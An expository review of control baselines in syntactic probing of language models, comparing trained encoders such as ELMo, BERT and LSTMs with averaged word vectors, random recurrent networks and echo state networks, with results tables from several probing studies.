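# Control baselines for syntactic probes: random recurrent networks, averaged word embeddings and the evidence for learned syntax

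## What a syntactic probe measures and why it needs a comparison

A syntactic probe is a small supervised model that predicts grammatical structure, such as a word's part of speech or the word it depends on, from the internal vectors of a language model. These vectors are long lists of numbers that a person cannot interpret by looking. Language models train on plain text without parse trees, so if a probe can recover a sentence's parse from the vectors, that is some evidence that the language model learned syntax from text alone.

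Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers acknowledge that a bias towards publishing positive results may have inflated this figure. A more basic problem is that a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to anything the language model learned. Researchers have tried to rule out those reasons by giving the same probe poorer inputs, such as averaged word vectors or the output of a network with random weights, or by changing the labels or the test sentences.

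### Word vectors, ELMo and BERT

A representation is the vector that a model assigns to a word or sentence at a given layer. The simplest kind is a static word embedding, which is the same for a word in every sentence, so "book" has one vector whether the sentence is about booking a flight or reading a book. A contextual representation depends on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt (2019), in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, describes a static embedding as a function from one vocabulary item to one vector, and a contextual model as a function from a whole text (w1, ..., wN) to a sequence of vectors (h1, ..., hN), one per word. The difference matters for syntax because a static vector cannot hold any information about which other words are in the sentence or how they connect.

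A recurrent neural network can produce contextual vectors by processing a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current word's vector, so the state at the tenth word can carry information about the first nine. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train to connect distant words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this problem with a separate memory cell and gates, small learned functions that control how much old memory to keep, how much new input to store and how much to output. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM left to right and another right to left, then joins their states at each word.

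*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a language model of this kind. ELMo computes a static vector for each word from its spelling, then passes these vectors through two bidirectional LSTM layers. During training on about 30 million sentences, the forward half predicts the next word and the backward half predicts the previous one. This gives three vectors per word, numbered 0 to 2 in the probing literature. ELMo0 is the static vector and contains nothing about context, not even the word's position. ELMo1 and ELMo2 come from the LSTM layers.

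BERT appeared later the same year, in Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), *BERT*. It is a transformer, so each layer recomputes every word's vector using all the other words at once, instead of processing the words in sequence. Training picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The base version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters; the large version has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters.

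Both models are small by 2026 standards, and newer research mostly studies models that predict text from left to right. But BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%, so much of the evidence about syntax in transformers comes from this family.

### How researchers train a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) separates four parts of a probing experiment that are easy to confuse: the original model, the dataset it was trained on, a second dataset that pairs sentences with linguistic labels, and the probe. The experimenter runs the original model over the labelled sentences and stores the vectors from one layer. The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the labels from those vectors and scores it by its accuracy on sentences held out from training.

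The original model's weights don't change while the probe is trained, so researchers call its vectors frozen. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the language model itself. Freezing ensures that training the probe adds no grammar to the language model, but the probe can still learn grammar itself. Belinkov points out that the score depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as on the model under study.

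The usual precaution is to keep the probe simple, often just a linear function of the vector. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that a probe should expose what is already in the vector, not "dig" for it. They also concede that researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish a probe from an ordinary parser. On their reading of the literature, the main difference is what the researcher intends to use it for.

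### Dependency trees and how to score them

Many syntactic probes try to recover a dependency tree, which links each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the governing word the head and the other the dependent. One word, the root, has no head within the sentence, and every other word has exactly one. A sentence of five words therefore has four edges. Their example "Book me the morning flight" has "book" as its root, and the edges are:

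- book – me
- book – flight
- flight – the
- flight – morning

The standard score for a probe's guess at such a tree is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true edges that the guess contains. "Undirected" means that a guess is not penalised for making "flight" the head of "book", and "unlabelled" means that it need not identify "flight" as the object.

Suppose the guess links every word to its neighbour, giving the edges book – me, me – the, the – morning and morning – flight. Two of these four edges, book – me and morning – flight, are in the true tree, so the UUAS is 2/4, or 50%. The guess gets this score even though it lacks the edge book – flight, which marks the flight as the thing to be booked, arguably the main grammatical fact about the sentence.

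This guess, known as the linear-chain baseline, gets a UUAS of 48.9% on the test sentences of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper text. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reports this figure and introduced the structural probe, which looks for a linear transformation of the vectors under which distances between words match distances in the tree. A UUAS of 50% from a probe is therefore roughly what one could get by knowing only the order of the words.

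The score also depends on the probe's design. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the structural probe's parameterization and replaced only its training objective with one from a conventional parser. On the same frozen vectors from multilingual BERT, the resulting parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where the gap was 11.1 points. The structural probe did better in all nine on a different metric, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. Since both probes used the same vectors, UUAS does not measure BERT alone.

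### Where a high score can come from

Belinkov asks the reader to imagine that a probe has scored 87.8. Is that high? One could compare it with a ceiling, such as human performance or the best dedicated system, but this only gives the distance to the best attainable score. It leaves open where the 87.8 came from, and there are three candidates:

- structure that the language model acquired in training
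- information already present in the words and their order
- regularities that the probe learns from its own labelled data

Most researchers who use probes want to find the structure a model acquired in training. But words and their order carry so much information about syntax that a probe could learn a lot from a representation that preserved only which words occur and where. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, distinguish syntactic structure, an abstract hierarchy that nobody can observe directly, from the devices that signal it, namely word order, function words and inflection. In their Finnish example "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta" ("the dog chased the cat from the room"), the endings mark the cat as the object and the room as the place the chase started from. A vector computed only from the spelling of "kissan" could encode its ending without any information about the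 rest of the sentence. English signals the same roles by position and by small words like "from", and "the" nearly always depends on a noun a little further on.

The effect of the probe's own training is harder to see, because it leaves no trace in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on 39,832 labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank and asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. With that many examples, a probe can learn from the labels that "the" is a determiner, and it needs the vector only to identify the word. The two unwanted sources can therefore combine to produce a high score. In principle, a strong enough probe with enough data could learn any task this way, provided the vectors lose no information about the sentence.

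### The argument behind the comparisons

To isolate what training contributed, researchers run the probe a second time on a control. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. The probe scores high on the trained model.
2. The same probe scores much lower on a control.
3. The control matches the trained model in everything except what training added.
4. So training added the structure.

For example, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe reached a UUAS of 77.0 on ELMo1 and 59.8 on Proj0, a control that runs ELMo's static embeddings through a bidirectional LSTM of the same size with random weights. They describe Proj0 as having all of ELMo1's representational capacity and none of its training. If so, the words, the architecture and the probe's own learning account for 59.8 points, and training accounts for the remaining 17.2.

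The estimated effect of training depends on the baseline. ELMo1 scores 28.1 points above the linear chain, but attributing that whole lead to training would include some 11 points that a random network also gains. Proj0 still reflects some training, because it uses the static embeddings that ELMo learned from text. Comparing ELMo1 with Proj0 therefore isolates the training of the recurrent layer that combines the words. It does not test whether ELMo learned anything grammatical about individual words.

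The conclusion also concerns only what the vectors contain. Hewitt acknowledges that probing addresses a proxy question, whether the model encodes a phenomenon in a form the probe can extract. The model may not use that information when it predicts words, and Belinkov counts this among the method's main limitations. Graichen and colleagues found a sign of this problem in their review. Models differ clearly in how well they handle different grammatical phenomena in their output, but probing succeeds at about the same rate for all of them.

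Each kind of control tests a different part of the argument. Control representations, which replace the trained model's vectors with simpler or untrained ones, provide the lower score in premise 2. Whether premise 3 holds depends on how closely they resemble the trained model. An average of word vectors is a weak match for ELMo because it lacks both the recurrent network and the training, so either could explain a gap in their scores. A random recurrent network is a better match because it also processes the words recurrently.

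Control labels keep the representation but replace the linguistic task with a random one. Hewitt and Liang assigned a random output to every word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and trained the probe to predict it. Since the outputs are arbitrary, the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity, the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one, therefore indicates how far memorisation could account for the real-task score. This tests an assumption in premise 3, that the probe does the same amount of its own learning on the trained model as on the control. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because Hewitt and Liang found that word identities are easier to recover from Proj0 than from ELMo's upper layer, so a probe may reach similar tagging scores on the two in different ways. Where that happens, a small gap between model and control would understate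 what training contributed.

Altered test data help check premise 1, specifically whether a high score on the trained model reflects syntax. For example, "Book me the morning flight" can become "Paint me the carpet theory", which has the same tree but none of the familiar word pairings. A probe that linked "flight" to "book" because they often occur together should do worse on the new sentence. One that recovers structure should do about as well as before, although word order and function words can still help it.

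Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because training may have added something other than structure. Kulmizev and Nivre discuss an experiment in which researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on text with scrambled word order. A dependency probe still decoded trees from the resulting vectors with considerable accuracy, even when the training text consisted of words sampled one by one, with no sentences. A model trained on such text would presumably beat a random network, but it did not learn from that text how words combine. An untrained control cannot detect this, so the comparison has to be with a model trained just as long on text with the syntax removed.

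## Averaged word vectors and untrained encoders on sentence-level syntax tasks

The simplest control representation is the unweighted average of a sentence's static word embeddings. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same average, so any syntax that a probe recovers from it must come from which words occur, not their order.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, used averaged word vectors and several networks with random weights as controls on ten tasks. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran the same tasks on each layer of Llama-3-8B and four other language models. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also reports layer-by-layer probes on them.

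### Ten tasks on one vector per sentence

In each task, the probe classifies a sentence using a single vector that represents the whole sentence. An encoder is the network that turns the word vectors into that single vector. Conneau and colleagues drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and parsed them automatically. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can detect nonlinear patterns in the vector, though a linear probe gave similar results on most tasks.

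Two of the tasks concern surface properties of the sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Five concern meaning, such as the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether two joined clauses appear in their original order. The remaining three concern syntax.

In the tree-depth task, a probe must predict the number of levels on the longest path from the root of the parse tree to a word. These are constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases, rather than the dependency trees described earlier. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so a probe could do well by estimating length. To prevent this, Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences so that depth no longer rose with length. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because much of its length comes from a flat list ("my past, my fears, and my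 thoughts"). The sampling worked, since a classifier given only the length gets 18.1%, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth.

The top-constituent task is to identify the sequence of phrases directly below the sentence node. For example, "[Then] [very dark gray letters on a black screen] [appeared] [.]" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The 20 possible answers are the 19 most frequent sequences and one class for all others.

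In the word-swap task, half the sentences have two adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", and the probe must classify each sentence as intact or altered.

The main encoder in the study, BiLSTM-max, runs a two-layer bidirectional LSTM over fastText vectors, which are static embeddings with 300 numbers per word. It then applies max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension across the words. Conneau and colleagues tested the encoder with random weights and after training on each of several tasks. These included reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding), predicting the next sentence, translating into French, German or Finnish, and writing out the sentence's parse tree. Another was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The fastText vectors stayed fixed throughout.

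| Representation | Tree depth | Top constituents | Word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 18.1 | 9.3 | 50.6 |
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 24.1 | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 | 50.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 46.2 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| BiLSTM-max, autoencoding | 45.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| BiLSTM-max, next sentence | 44.6 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
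| BiLSTM-max, inference | 41.6 | 70.5 | 65.1 |
| BiLSTM-max, translation | 50.9–52.3 | 81.9–82.5 | 71.7–73.7 |
| BiLSTM-max, parse trees | 63.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 84.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |

The labels for tree depth and top constituents come from an automatic parser, so the ceiling for both tasks is the share of labels that a linguist judged correct in a sample of 200 sentences. The ceiling for word swap is human accuracy.

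### What an average of word vectors retains

Averaged word vectors score about twice the majority rate on tree depth and 68.1% on a 20-way choice between phrase sequences. Conneau and colleagues offer two explanations for such results.

Averaged vectors do well on the tense and number tasks partly because sentences are redundant. Most sentences with several verbs use the same tense for all of them. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence. The corresponding figures are 75.9% for the number of the subject and 78.7% for the number of the object. Static embeddings encode a word's tense or number, so their average reflects the majority, and a probe can give the right answer without finding the main verb. Averaged vectors score 89.1, 82.1 and 79.8 on the three tasks. The probe can't reach these scores by memorising target words, because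 no target word occurs in both the training and the test sentences.

The other explanation, which Conneau and colleagues conjecture but did not test, is that embeddings encode parts of speech. A question like "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a wh-word and will often contain an auxiliary verb, which together are enough to guess its top constituents. A classifier based on word counts can use the same cue, but only for words it has seen with that label. It reaches 41.9, some 26 points below the averaged embeddings. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned what "did" signals can apply it to "would". Individual words may also help predict tree depth, since words like "because" and "that" often introduce an embedded clause.

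Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish classes that differ only in word order. They score 50.8 on word swap and 54.8 on clause order, where chance is 50. They should also have trouble when the subject's number differs from that of most nouns around it, which is when finding the subject matters for predicting its number.

The averaging result has held up well. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, ran the ten tasks independently and got 36.7 on tree depth and 67.1 on top constituents with averaged fastText vectors. However, the older word2vec vectors, also averaged, reached only 28.7 on tree depth, so a trained encoder's advantage on that task would look eight points larger with word2vec as the control than with fastText.

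An average is also free of context only if the vectors in it are. Perone and colleagues averaged ELMo's contextual vectors and got 48.6 on tree depth, 84.5 on top constituents and 85.2 on word swap. The context in these vectors evidently survives averaging. (The ELMo vectors were also ten times as long as the fastText ones, which probably helped.)

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, found the same pattern with newer models:

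| Representation | Tree depth | Top constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe (static) | 34.8 | 65.5 |
| Averaged RoBERTa | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| Averaged Llama | 39.9 | 82.2 |
| SBERT | 29.9 | 63.0 |
| SimCSE | 28.9 | 56.7 |

SBERT and SimCSE are transformers trained further to produce useful sentence vectors, and both score below averaged static word vectors. This training favours similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings, which requires little information about the shape of the syntax tree. The low scores show that the final sentence vector is a poor source of syntactic information, but the underlying transformer may still encode syntax.

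### Untrained encoders as a stronger control

Using the untrained BiLSTM-max as the control, instead of the average, changes the conclusions considerably.

On tree depth, the autoencoder is 8.4 points above the average but 0.7 below the untrained network. The inference-trained encoder is 4.5 points above the average and 4.6 below the untrained network. Translation training leads the average by about 14 or 15 points and the untrained network by 5 or 6. Judged against the untrained network, only translation and parsing taught the encoder something about tree depth, whereas a comparison with the average alone would suggest that all of these training tasks did.

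The encoder trained on parsing learned from the output of the same parser that labelled the probing data. It scores 89.6 on the top constituents task, above the estimated ceiling of 84. Conneau and colleagues conclude that it learned to reproduce the parser's errors, and they think its high scores on the parser-labelled tasks are probably an artefact.

Random weights help because they make the sentence vector depend on word order. At each step the network multiplies its state by the same random matrix, so a word's effect on the result depends on its position. Swapping two words then changes the vector, and a probe with 100,000 examples can learn which changes indicate a swap. This doesn't require a syntax tree, since a naive Bayes classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words scores 63.8 on word swap by detecting unlikely pairs. The untrained network's score of 70.6 is therefore evidence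 that its vectors preserve some information about word order, which the probe learns to use.

### How architecture and pooling change the untrained score

Conneau and colleagues also tested two other encoders. BiLSTM-last uses only the state at the final word instead of max-pooling. The gated convolutional network stacks eight layers of filters, each covering three adjacent positions, and then applies max-pooling. The next table gives each encoder's accuracy before and after training on English–German translation.

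| Encoder | Tree depth | Top constituents | Word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 46.2 → 52.3 | 71.8 → 82.2 | 70.6 → 72.1 |
| BiLSTM-last | 28.5 → 42.1 | 76.3 → 81.8 | 49.8 → 60.6 |
| Convolutional | 30.3 → 50.5 | 47.5 → 81.7 | 62.0 → 72.3 |

After training, BiLSTM-max and the convolutional network score within two points of each other on all three tasks. But training adds 6.1 points on tree depth and 10.4 on top constituents for BiLSTM-max, against 20.2 and 34.2 for the convolutional network. The gain is more naturally read as the distance from a starting point set by the architecture than as a measure of how much syntax an encoder learned. On the second reading, the convolutional network would have learned about three times as much syntax as BiLSTM-max but reached nearly the same scores. A small gain may mean only that the random network's output already contained most of the information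 the probe needed.

Pooling also has a large effect. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), which introduced InferSent, a BiLSTM-max trained on inference, examined which words supply the maximum values. In the untrained network, these values come fairly evenly from the whole sentence, with some preference for the first and last words, whereas in the trained network they come mostly from a few words that carry most of the meaning. An untrained max-pooled vector thus samples the sentence broadly, while the final state of a random LSTM mostly reflects the last few words. On the surface task of identifying which word a sentence contains, the untrained BiLSTM-max scores 88.8 and the untrained BiLSTM-last 43.8, which fits this account.

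Top constituents are an exception, with the untrained BiLSTM-last ahead by 76.3 to 71.8. Conneau and colleagues don't discuss why. It may be because the label includes the closing punctuation mark, which the final state should retain especially well.

Untrained encoders can also score much lower. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed the vector of the marker that BERT places before each sentence. At the ninth layer, trained BERT scored 83.1 on top constituents, close to the translation-trained encoders above. With random weights, the same layer scored 43.3, 25 points below averaged fastText vectors. An untrained BERT also has random word vectors, so this gap of almost 40 points includes everything the model learned about individual words in training.

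### Random projections, random LSTMs and echo state networks

Untrained encoders had been observed to do well, so Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built random encoders to see how much training adds. Each encoder turns pre-trained 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors into a 4,096-dimensional sentence vector.

The random projection multiplies each word vector by a random matrix W with 4,096 rows and 300 columns, then takes the mean or maximum over the words. The entries of W come from a uniform distribution between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the length of the word vector. Word order has no effect on the result. With mean pooling, the projection adds no information to the averaged word vectors, because the mean of the projected vectors equals the projection of the mean. With max pooling, it can retain details that averaging loses.

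The random LSTM is a bidirectional LSTM with weights from the same kind of distribution, scaled to its own size, followed by pooling.

The echo state network, which comes from a field called reservoir computing, is a simpler recurrent network. In the version that Wieting and Kiela used, the state at word i is

hᵢ = f(A eᵢ + B hᵢ₋₁)

where A and B are fixed random matrices and f is either the identity or a function that sets negative values to zero. The distinctive part is the choice of B. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, should normally be below 1, so that the influence of earlier words fades gradually and the state depends only on the input. Wieting and Kiela tuned this radius, the scale of A and the proportion of zeros in B. They ran the network in both directions and pooled the states.

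They compared these encoders with InferSent and with SkipThought, a recurrent encoder that learns by predicting the neighbouring sentences. The probe was linear.

| Encoder | Tree depth | Top constituents | Word swap | Clause order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe (300 numbers) | 32.0 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Random projection | 33.0 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Random LSTM | 35.6 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 63.1 |
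| Echo state network | 36.9 | 76.2 | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| InferSent (trained) | 37.1 | 78.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| SkipThought (trained) | 39.5 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

On the top constituents task, the random projection scores 8.6 points higher than the average without any information about word order. Comparing a trained encoder's 4,096-dimensional vector with a 300-dimensional average therefore overstates the effect of training, because a longer vector gives the probe more parameters and makes classes easier to separate. Wieting and Kiela recommend using as the baseline either a random projection of the same length as the encoder's vector or a randomly initialised copy of the encoder.

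Trained encoders have their clearest advantage on tasks where order matters. SkipThought beats the echo state network by 8.6 points on clause order, 6.5 on word swap and 5.9 on top constituents, even though it uses older word vectors, which Wieting and Kiela suspect held it back. On tasks that depend mainly on particular words, such as tense and number, the random encoders come close to the trained ones. On tree depth, the best trained encoder leads by only 2.6 points. Tree depth depends more on the full hierarchy than the other two syntax tasks do, so this result is weak evidence that the trained encoders learned much about that hierarchy.

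These systems are only partly random, because they use trained GloVe word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela replaced those vectors with random ones, accuracy on ten practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment or question types, fell by 5.4 points on average. The distribution of the random weights also matters. Drawing them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 reduced the random LSTM's average score on those tasks from 81.8 to 69.4. Using a poorly scaled random network as the baseline would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of training.

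*Neural Language Priors* (Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to other untrained architectures, using only practical tasks. Widening a convolutional encoder's window from three words to four lowered accuracy on all eight tasks. A tree-LSTM with random weights, which combines words in the order given by a parser, benefited little from the parse. It stood out only on question classification, where it scored 90.3, compared with 88.5 for a random projection and 89.2 for a random LSTM without a parse.

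### The semantic intruder and the disagreement between the two studies

Conneau and colleagues could not explain the result on one of their ten tasks, detecting semantic intruders. In half the sentences, one noun or verb has been replaced by another, such as "ploy" by "spoonful". The replacement forms word pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so unusual word pairs don't reveal the change. Averaged vectors score 54.2, near chance. The untrained BiLSTM-max scores 73.3, and most training barely changes this. The trained versions score between 73.2 and 73.6, except the one trained on inference, which scores 62.1.

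Information about position shouldn't help here, because the replacement word can occur anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that other biases of the architecture are responsible. They also found that people rated 62% of sentences as unaltered, whereas the probe on the untrained network labelled 83% as altered. The probe correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you" (originally "undermine"), although people found the sentence perfectly acceptable. Conneau and colleagues could see no pattern in the probe's errors.

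Other researchers have not reproduced the high score. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, which also uses max-pooling, scored 49.7. None of the eleven representations that Perone and colleagues tested exceeded 59.2, and Jawahar and colleagues got 65.2 from the best layer of trained BERT. A random network is unlikely to detect odd words better than BERT does.

The two studies' results also differ on syntax tasks. With a linear probe in both, the untrained BiLSTM-max of Conneau and colleagues scored 43.1 on tree depth and 70.3 on word swap, while Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 35.6 and 55.2. On top constituents, the BiLSTM-max scored lower, at 68.8 against 76.2. The results for averaged word vectors are close, at 32.3 and 32.0 on tree depth and 63.1 and 62.7 on top constituents, so the differences probably come from the encoders rather than the word vectors or the probe.

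Wieting and Kiela describe one fault that could produce such differences. Software that processes sentences in batches pads the shorter ones with zeros. If max-pooling includes this padding, any feature that is negative throughout a padded sentence becomes zero. The standard evaluation code sorts sentences by length before batching, so the affected sentences are not a random sample. In a film-review task, the fault affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those had the same label, which gave the probe a cue unrelated to language. The original InferSent results used this kind of pooling. Wieting and Kiela did not test the fault on the intruder task, so its role there is conjecture. It would fit one pattern in the 2018 results, where scores near 73 occur only in the two encoders that use max-pooling, and BiLSTM-last stays between 49.6 and 55.6.

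This matters for the finding that an untrained encoder beats an inference-trained one on tree depth. In Wieting and Kiela's version, InferSent instead leads the random LSTM by 1.5 points. In both studies, training on inference still adds little on this task. But the untrained score of 46.2 is much less reliable than the 37.1 for averaged vectors. Rerunning the 2018 encoders with the padding excluded from the maximum would show how much of the untrained score comes from the padding.

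## A random recurrent network on word tagging, with less and less training data for the probe

In a tagging task, the probe labels each word from that word's own vector, with no pooling step, so padding cannot distort the comparison as it may have done for whole sentences. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained LSTMs with an untrained one on two tagging tasks, varying the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. With all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on a harder task. With 1% of the labels, it fell more than 20 points behind on both.

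### Matched networks and two kinds of tag

Zhang and Bowman's main question was which training task teaches a network the most syntax. Earlier comparisons had often mixed up the task with the training text, so they kept the text and the size of the network constant. The four tasks were:

- language modelling, either in both directions, as in ELMo, or only forwards
- translation from English into German
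- predicting an adjacent sentence (skip-thought)
- autoencoding

The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million English sentences, mostly news and discussion of news. The translation networks had at most 5 million, because no more translated sentences were available. Each network has two LSTM layers and gives every word a vector of 1,000 numbers per layer. In the bidirectional networks, 500 of these come from each direction.

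All the untrained network's weights are random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and its biases are zero. Its word vectors are random too, whereas the untrained sentence encoders described above used trained static embeddings. The probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which gives it over a million weights.

One task was to predict part-of-speech tags on the Penn Treebank, which has about 50,000 sentences and 45 tags. The other was to predict supertags on a version of the same text annotated with combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). In CCG, a word's category specifies what it combines with. The basic categories include N for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A category X/Y needs a Y on its right to form an X, and X\Y needs a Y on its left.

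In Zhang and Bowman's example sentence, "Soon she was running the office", "the" has the supertag NP/N because it takes the noun "office" on its right and forms a noun phrase. "Running" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP, so it needs an object on its right and then a subject on its left. In "she was running", it has no object, so its supertag would be S\NP, but its part of speech would stay the same. The data has 1,327 supertags. The correct supertags for a sentence leave only a few possible parses, so supertagging tests more syntax than part-of-speech tagging does, even though the probe never outputs a tree.

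As a baseline without any context, Zhang and Bowman gave each word the tag it has most often in the probe's training data.

### The scores as the labels run out

The table shows accuracy for the better LSTM layer of each network. The language model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences. Ranges cover two random initialisations of the untrained network.

| Task | Probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
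|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7–93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5–90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.3–85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9–62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on the full data, the untrained network beats the baseline by 3.8 points on parts of speech and 13.8 on supertags, more than half of the language model's leads of 7.0 and 21.5 points. With 10% of the data, the untrained network's lead falls to about a quarter of the language model's on parts of speech and two fifths on supertags. With 1%, about 400 sentences, the untrained network scores below the baseline on both tasks.

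The language model's lead over the baseline on supertags stays nearly constant, at 21.5, 21.8 and 21.6 points for the three data sizes. The model's accuracy falls as labels become scarce, but only about as fast as the accuracy of giving each word its most common tag.

Part of the gap between the trained and untrained networks comes from the word vectors. Zhang and Bowman also probed the static vectors beneath the LSTM layers. When the probe has all the labels, the language model's static vectors score 90.6 on parts of speech and random ones score 90.2. The probe can evidently learn the usual tag of each random vector if it has enough examples. With 1% of the labels, the scores are 89.7 and about 79. Trained vectors let the probe generalise from similar words to ones that its 400 sentences don't contain, while random vectors give it no information about those words.

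These 10 points are about half of the 20-point gap between the LSTM layers at that data size. On supertags, the static vectors differ by 8 or 9 points and the LSTM layers by about 22. The figures are not strictly additive, but they suggest that much of the benefit of training at 1% comes from knowledge about individual words. A control such as Proj0, which keeps the trained static vectors, would exclude most of that benefit.

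The untrained network's LSTM layers can even lower the probe's score. With 1% of the part-of-speech labels for training, the probe scores at most 74.5 on these layers, about 5 points less than on the random word vectors that the layers receive as input. The probe has to find the current word in a mixture of words, and 400 sentences are too few to learn how.

### How random recurrence helps a probe

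The gates of an LSTM complicate the algebra, so it is easier to start from the echo state network's formula, hᵢ = f(A eᵢ + B hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the vector of word i and A and B are fixed random matrices. If f leaves its input unchanged, substituting the formula into itself gives

hᵢ = A eᵢ + BA eᵢ₋₁ + B²A eᵢ₋₂ + …

The state is therefore a sum over the current word and all the words before it, where each word's vector is multiplied by a different matrix depending on its distance from the current word. None of this requires training. A second network running from right to left adds the words that follow.

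A toy version with one number per word shows how a probe could use such a state. Let "they" be 1, "the" be 2, "run" be 3 and "enjoy" be 4, and let A be 1 and B be 0.1. The states for "they enjoy the run" are then:

- they: 1
- enjoy: 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1
- the: 2 + 0.1 × 4.1 = 2.41
- run: 3 + 0.1 × 2.41 = 3.241

The digits of the last state give the words of the sentence in reverse order. Suppose the probe must decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb. The state at "run" starts with 3.2 after "the" and with 3.1 after "they". From a few labelled examples, the probe can learn to label "run" a noun when the state is above 3.15 and a verb when it is below. It gets both cases right even though the recurrence contains no grammar.

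The rule fails on a new neighbouring word. If "we" is 5, "we run" gives 3.5 and the probe labels "run" a noun. Because the numbers are arbitrary, what the probe learned from "they" doesn't help with "we", and it must learn each combination from its own examples. In a trained model, "we" and "they" would probably have similar vectors, so one rule would cover both.

This is essentially Zhang and Bowman's hypothesis, that the probe recovers the neighbouring words from the random state and memorises which configurations of words go with which tags. It would explain why the probe's accuracy on the untrained network depends so heavily on the amount of labelled data. The 50,000-word vocabulary they used allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs of neighbours. The full training data contains enough of the common pairs to be useful, but 400 sentences contain very few.

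Their untrained LSTM should mix words in much the same way. With small random weights and no biases, all its gates stay close to one half, so the memory cell keeps roughly half its old content at each step. A word's influence on the cell therefore fades over the next few words, and the nearest neighbours, which matter most for tagging, have the strongest influence.

### Reservoir computing

Engineers had used this arrangement deliberately for years before anyone applied it to probes. In reservoir computing, they leave a random recurrent network (the reservoir) fixed and train only a read-out, usually linear, to turn its states into the desired output. Lukoševičius and Jaeger's *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training* dates the approach to 2001, when Wolfgang Maass and Jaeger independently proposed versions of it. Recurrent networks were hard to train at the time,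 whereas a linear read-out needed only linear regression. Jaeger called his version an echo state network because its states are "echoes" of the input history.

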